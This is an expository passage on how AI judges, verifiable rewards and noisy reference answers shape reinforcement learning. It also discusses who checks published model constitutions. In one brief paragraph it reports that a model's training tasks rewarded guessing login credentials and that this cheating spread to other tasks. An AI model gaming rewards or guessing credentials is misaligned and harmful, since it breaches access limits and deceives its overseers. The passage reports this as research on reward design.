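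Many of the disputes came from the rubric. For relevance, judges had to consider whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims", which is nearly the same as the question about factual support. Judges then disagreed about pages that were on the right topic but contradicted the claim. Counting their votes can't determine what the criterion was meant to measure, so a person had to decide.

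Judges can also agree and be wrong. All eight judges tested against the finished labels were too strict about relevance. Under those labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant, but the judges accepted only 42.9% to 72.0%. Voting doesn't remove an error when the judges err in the same direction, just as it doesn't remove a bias that raters share.

On factual support, the judges caught about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the most obvious ones, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims the source supported. Leung and colleagues warn that a policy trained against such judges might learn to hedge or cite less, but they did not test this by training one.

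Price was a poor guide to a judge's quality. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive judge, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. It scored highest on factual support, but the differences between judges there were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was best on relevance. Both models had helped produce the reference labels, which may have raised their scores. On the disputed cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus 4.6 no longer led on factual support.

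These results all come from a single document full of planted errors, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary citations. Earlier research is mixed on how much a weak judge matters. Leung and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that stronger judges did not confirm gains measured by a weak rubric judge, and Burns and colleagues (2023), who found that a weak supervisor still improved a stronger model considerably.

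### Automatic checks

Automatic checks go furthest in replacing human raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer, or runs its code against tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. The policy can't increase its reward through flattery, and there is no learned reward model with errors to exploit.

People still choose the tasks, supply the reference answers and write the tests, and a task can reward behavior its designers didn't intend. Anthropic reports that some of the computer-use tasks in Mythos 5.1's training accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related cheating spread to tasks outside the training set. The company audited all the computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

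The checks also cover a narrow range of qualities. A program can confirm that an answer to a math problem is right, but not that an explanation is kind or helpful to a beginner. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore see automatic rewards as a complement to human feedback rather than a replacement. They add that right answers to hard problems may be so rare that the policy has little to learn from.

Reference answers can be wrong too, and the harm this does to training is easy to underestimate when some of the answers labeled wrong are actually right. Several studies had suggested that wrong answers hardly matter. In one from 2025, a model trained entirely on answers labeled wrong for math problems came within 5% of one trained on right answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, March 2026) traces this result to mislabeled answers. Of 20 supposedly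 wrong answers that were checked, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize the right answer in a different format.

They used GPT-5 models and manual checks to remove the correct answers, which made up at least 16% of the data, and retrained on the remaining 12,769 problems. The table shows the four kinds of noise they tested. The first three rows are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model, and the last is for five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters.

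| What earned the reward | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching a wrong answer that the model itself had produced | 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with correct reference answers |
| Putting any answer in the required format | About the same as with wrong answers, or up to 5.6% better |
| Matching a random number | 6.7% to 27.8% lower than before training |
| Matching a database query from a dataset with real human errors | 5.7% to 12.1% lower than with corrected queries |

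Random error in preference labels does fairly little damage, because correct labels on similar pairs outweigh the wrong ones. A math problem, however, has just one reference answer, and a program grades every attempt against it. Zhu and Kang used group relative policy optimization, which scores each attempt relative to the group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which 8 are right, 4 give the same wrong answer and 4 give other wrong answers (invented numbers). With a correct reference answer, each right attempt gets +1 and every other attempt gets −1. If the reference is instead the wrong answer that 4 attempts gave, those attempts get +1.73 and the right ones get −0.58, so training makes that mistake more likely and the right answer less likely.

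The same arithmetic may explain why random numbers did the most harm. Usually no attempt matches the number, so every attempt gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If one attempt in 16 matches by luck, it gets +3.87, so training reinforces it much more strongly than it would a right answer when half the attempts are right.

Other measurements fit this explanation. The model earned 149% more reward when training on its own wrong answers than on correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs also became less varied. When allowed several attempts at each test problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

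Smaller amounts of noise did less damage, but even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 1.5%. With 50% wrong answers, Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms, and all of them scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on correct answers. One of the five corrects the rewards for a known error rate, much as Chowdhury and colleagues correct preference labels. Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, but it assumes that errors are equally likely on every problem, which was not the case.

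The last row of the table is the most relevant to developers because it uses real errors, from a public dataset of questions paired with database queries called BIRD. One researcher corrected a sample of 600 examples and another verified the corrections. They found faults in 372 of the examples, or 62%. Some of these may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous question, though the researchers disagreed on only two. The algorithm that corrects for a known error rate did not reliably help here either.

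The evidence on artificial noise is narrower because it comes from one small model on one kind of task. Even so, a developer who replaces raters with reference answers still depends on careful human work.

### Who checks the rules and the judges

All of these signals depend on human judgment, so much of the dispute is over where it should enter. Supporters of written principles argue that people can at least read them. Critics could have questioned the instruction that apparently caused InstructGPT's hedging, for example, if they had read it before training. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can understand or summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, even when a developer publishes the labels. They also observe that every developer has to choose some principles, whether or not it writes them down.

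Anthropic's constitution has already drawn criticism of this kind. In one of its examples, a user asks whether they could have prevented their pet's death, and they could have. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) argues that the recommended reply commits "a lie of omission", which might be acceptable if the user wants reassurance but not if they want to know whether the vet failed them. This is an honest disagreement, like many of those in Anthropic's old preference labels. Anyone can dispute the example because it is published, whereas the same judgment would have gone unnoticed as one label among 100,000.

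Critics reply that the judgment has moved to where fewer people can check it. Bai and colleagues themselves warned that automated supervision might obscure how decisions get made. A company can also revise its principles whenever it likes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like Anthropic to promise to consult at least Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say publicly if it overrules either.

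The concentration of power is not entirely new, since a few OpenAI researchers wrote the instructions that InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors followed. The more serious problem is that people can't tell from a published rule how a judge will apply it. Leung and colleagues gave eight judges the same instructions, but one accepted 42.9% of the sources and another accepted 72.0%.

People can find an AI judge's faults by checking a sample of its decisions, which takes far fewer human labels than training a reward model. About 385 random decisions are enough to estimate how often the judge is wrong to within five percentage points. But if 2% of the decisions concern medicine, the sample will include only about eight of them, so a developer has to sample medical decisions separately to learn whether the judge is reliable on them.
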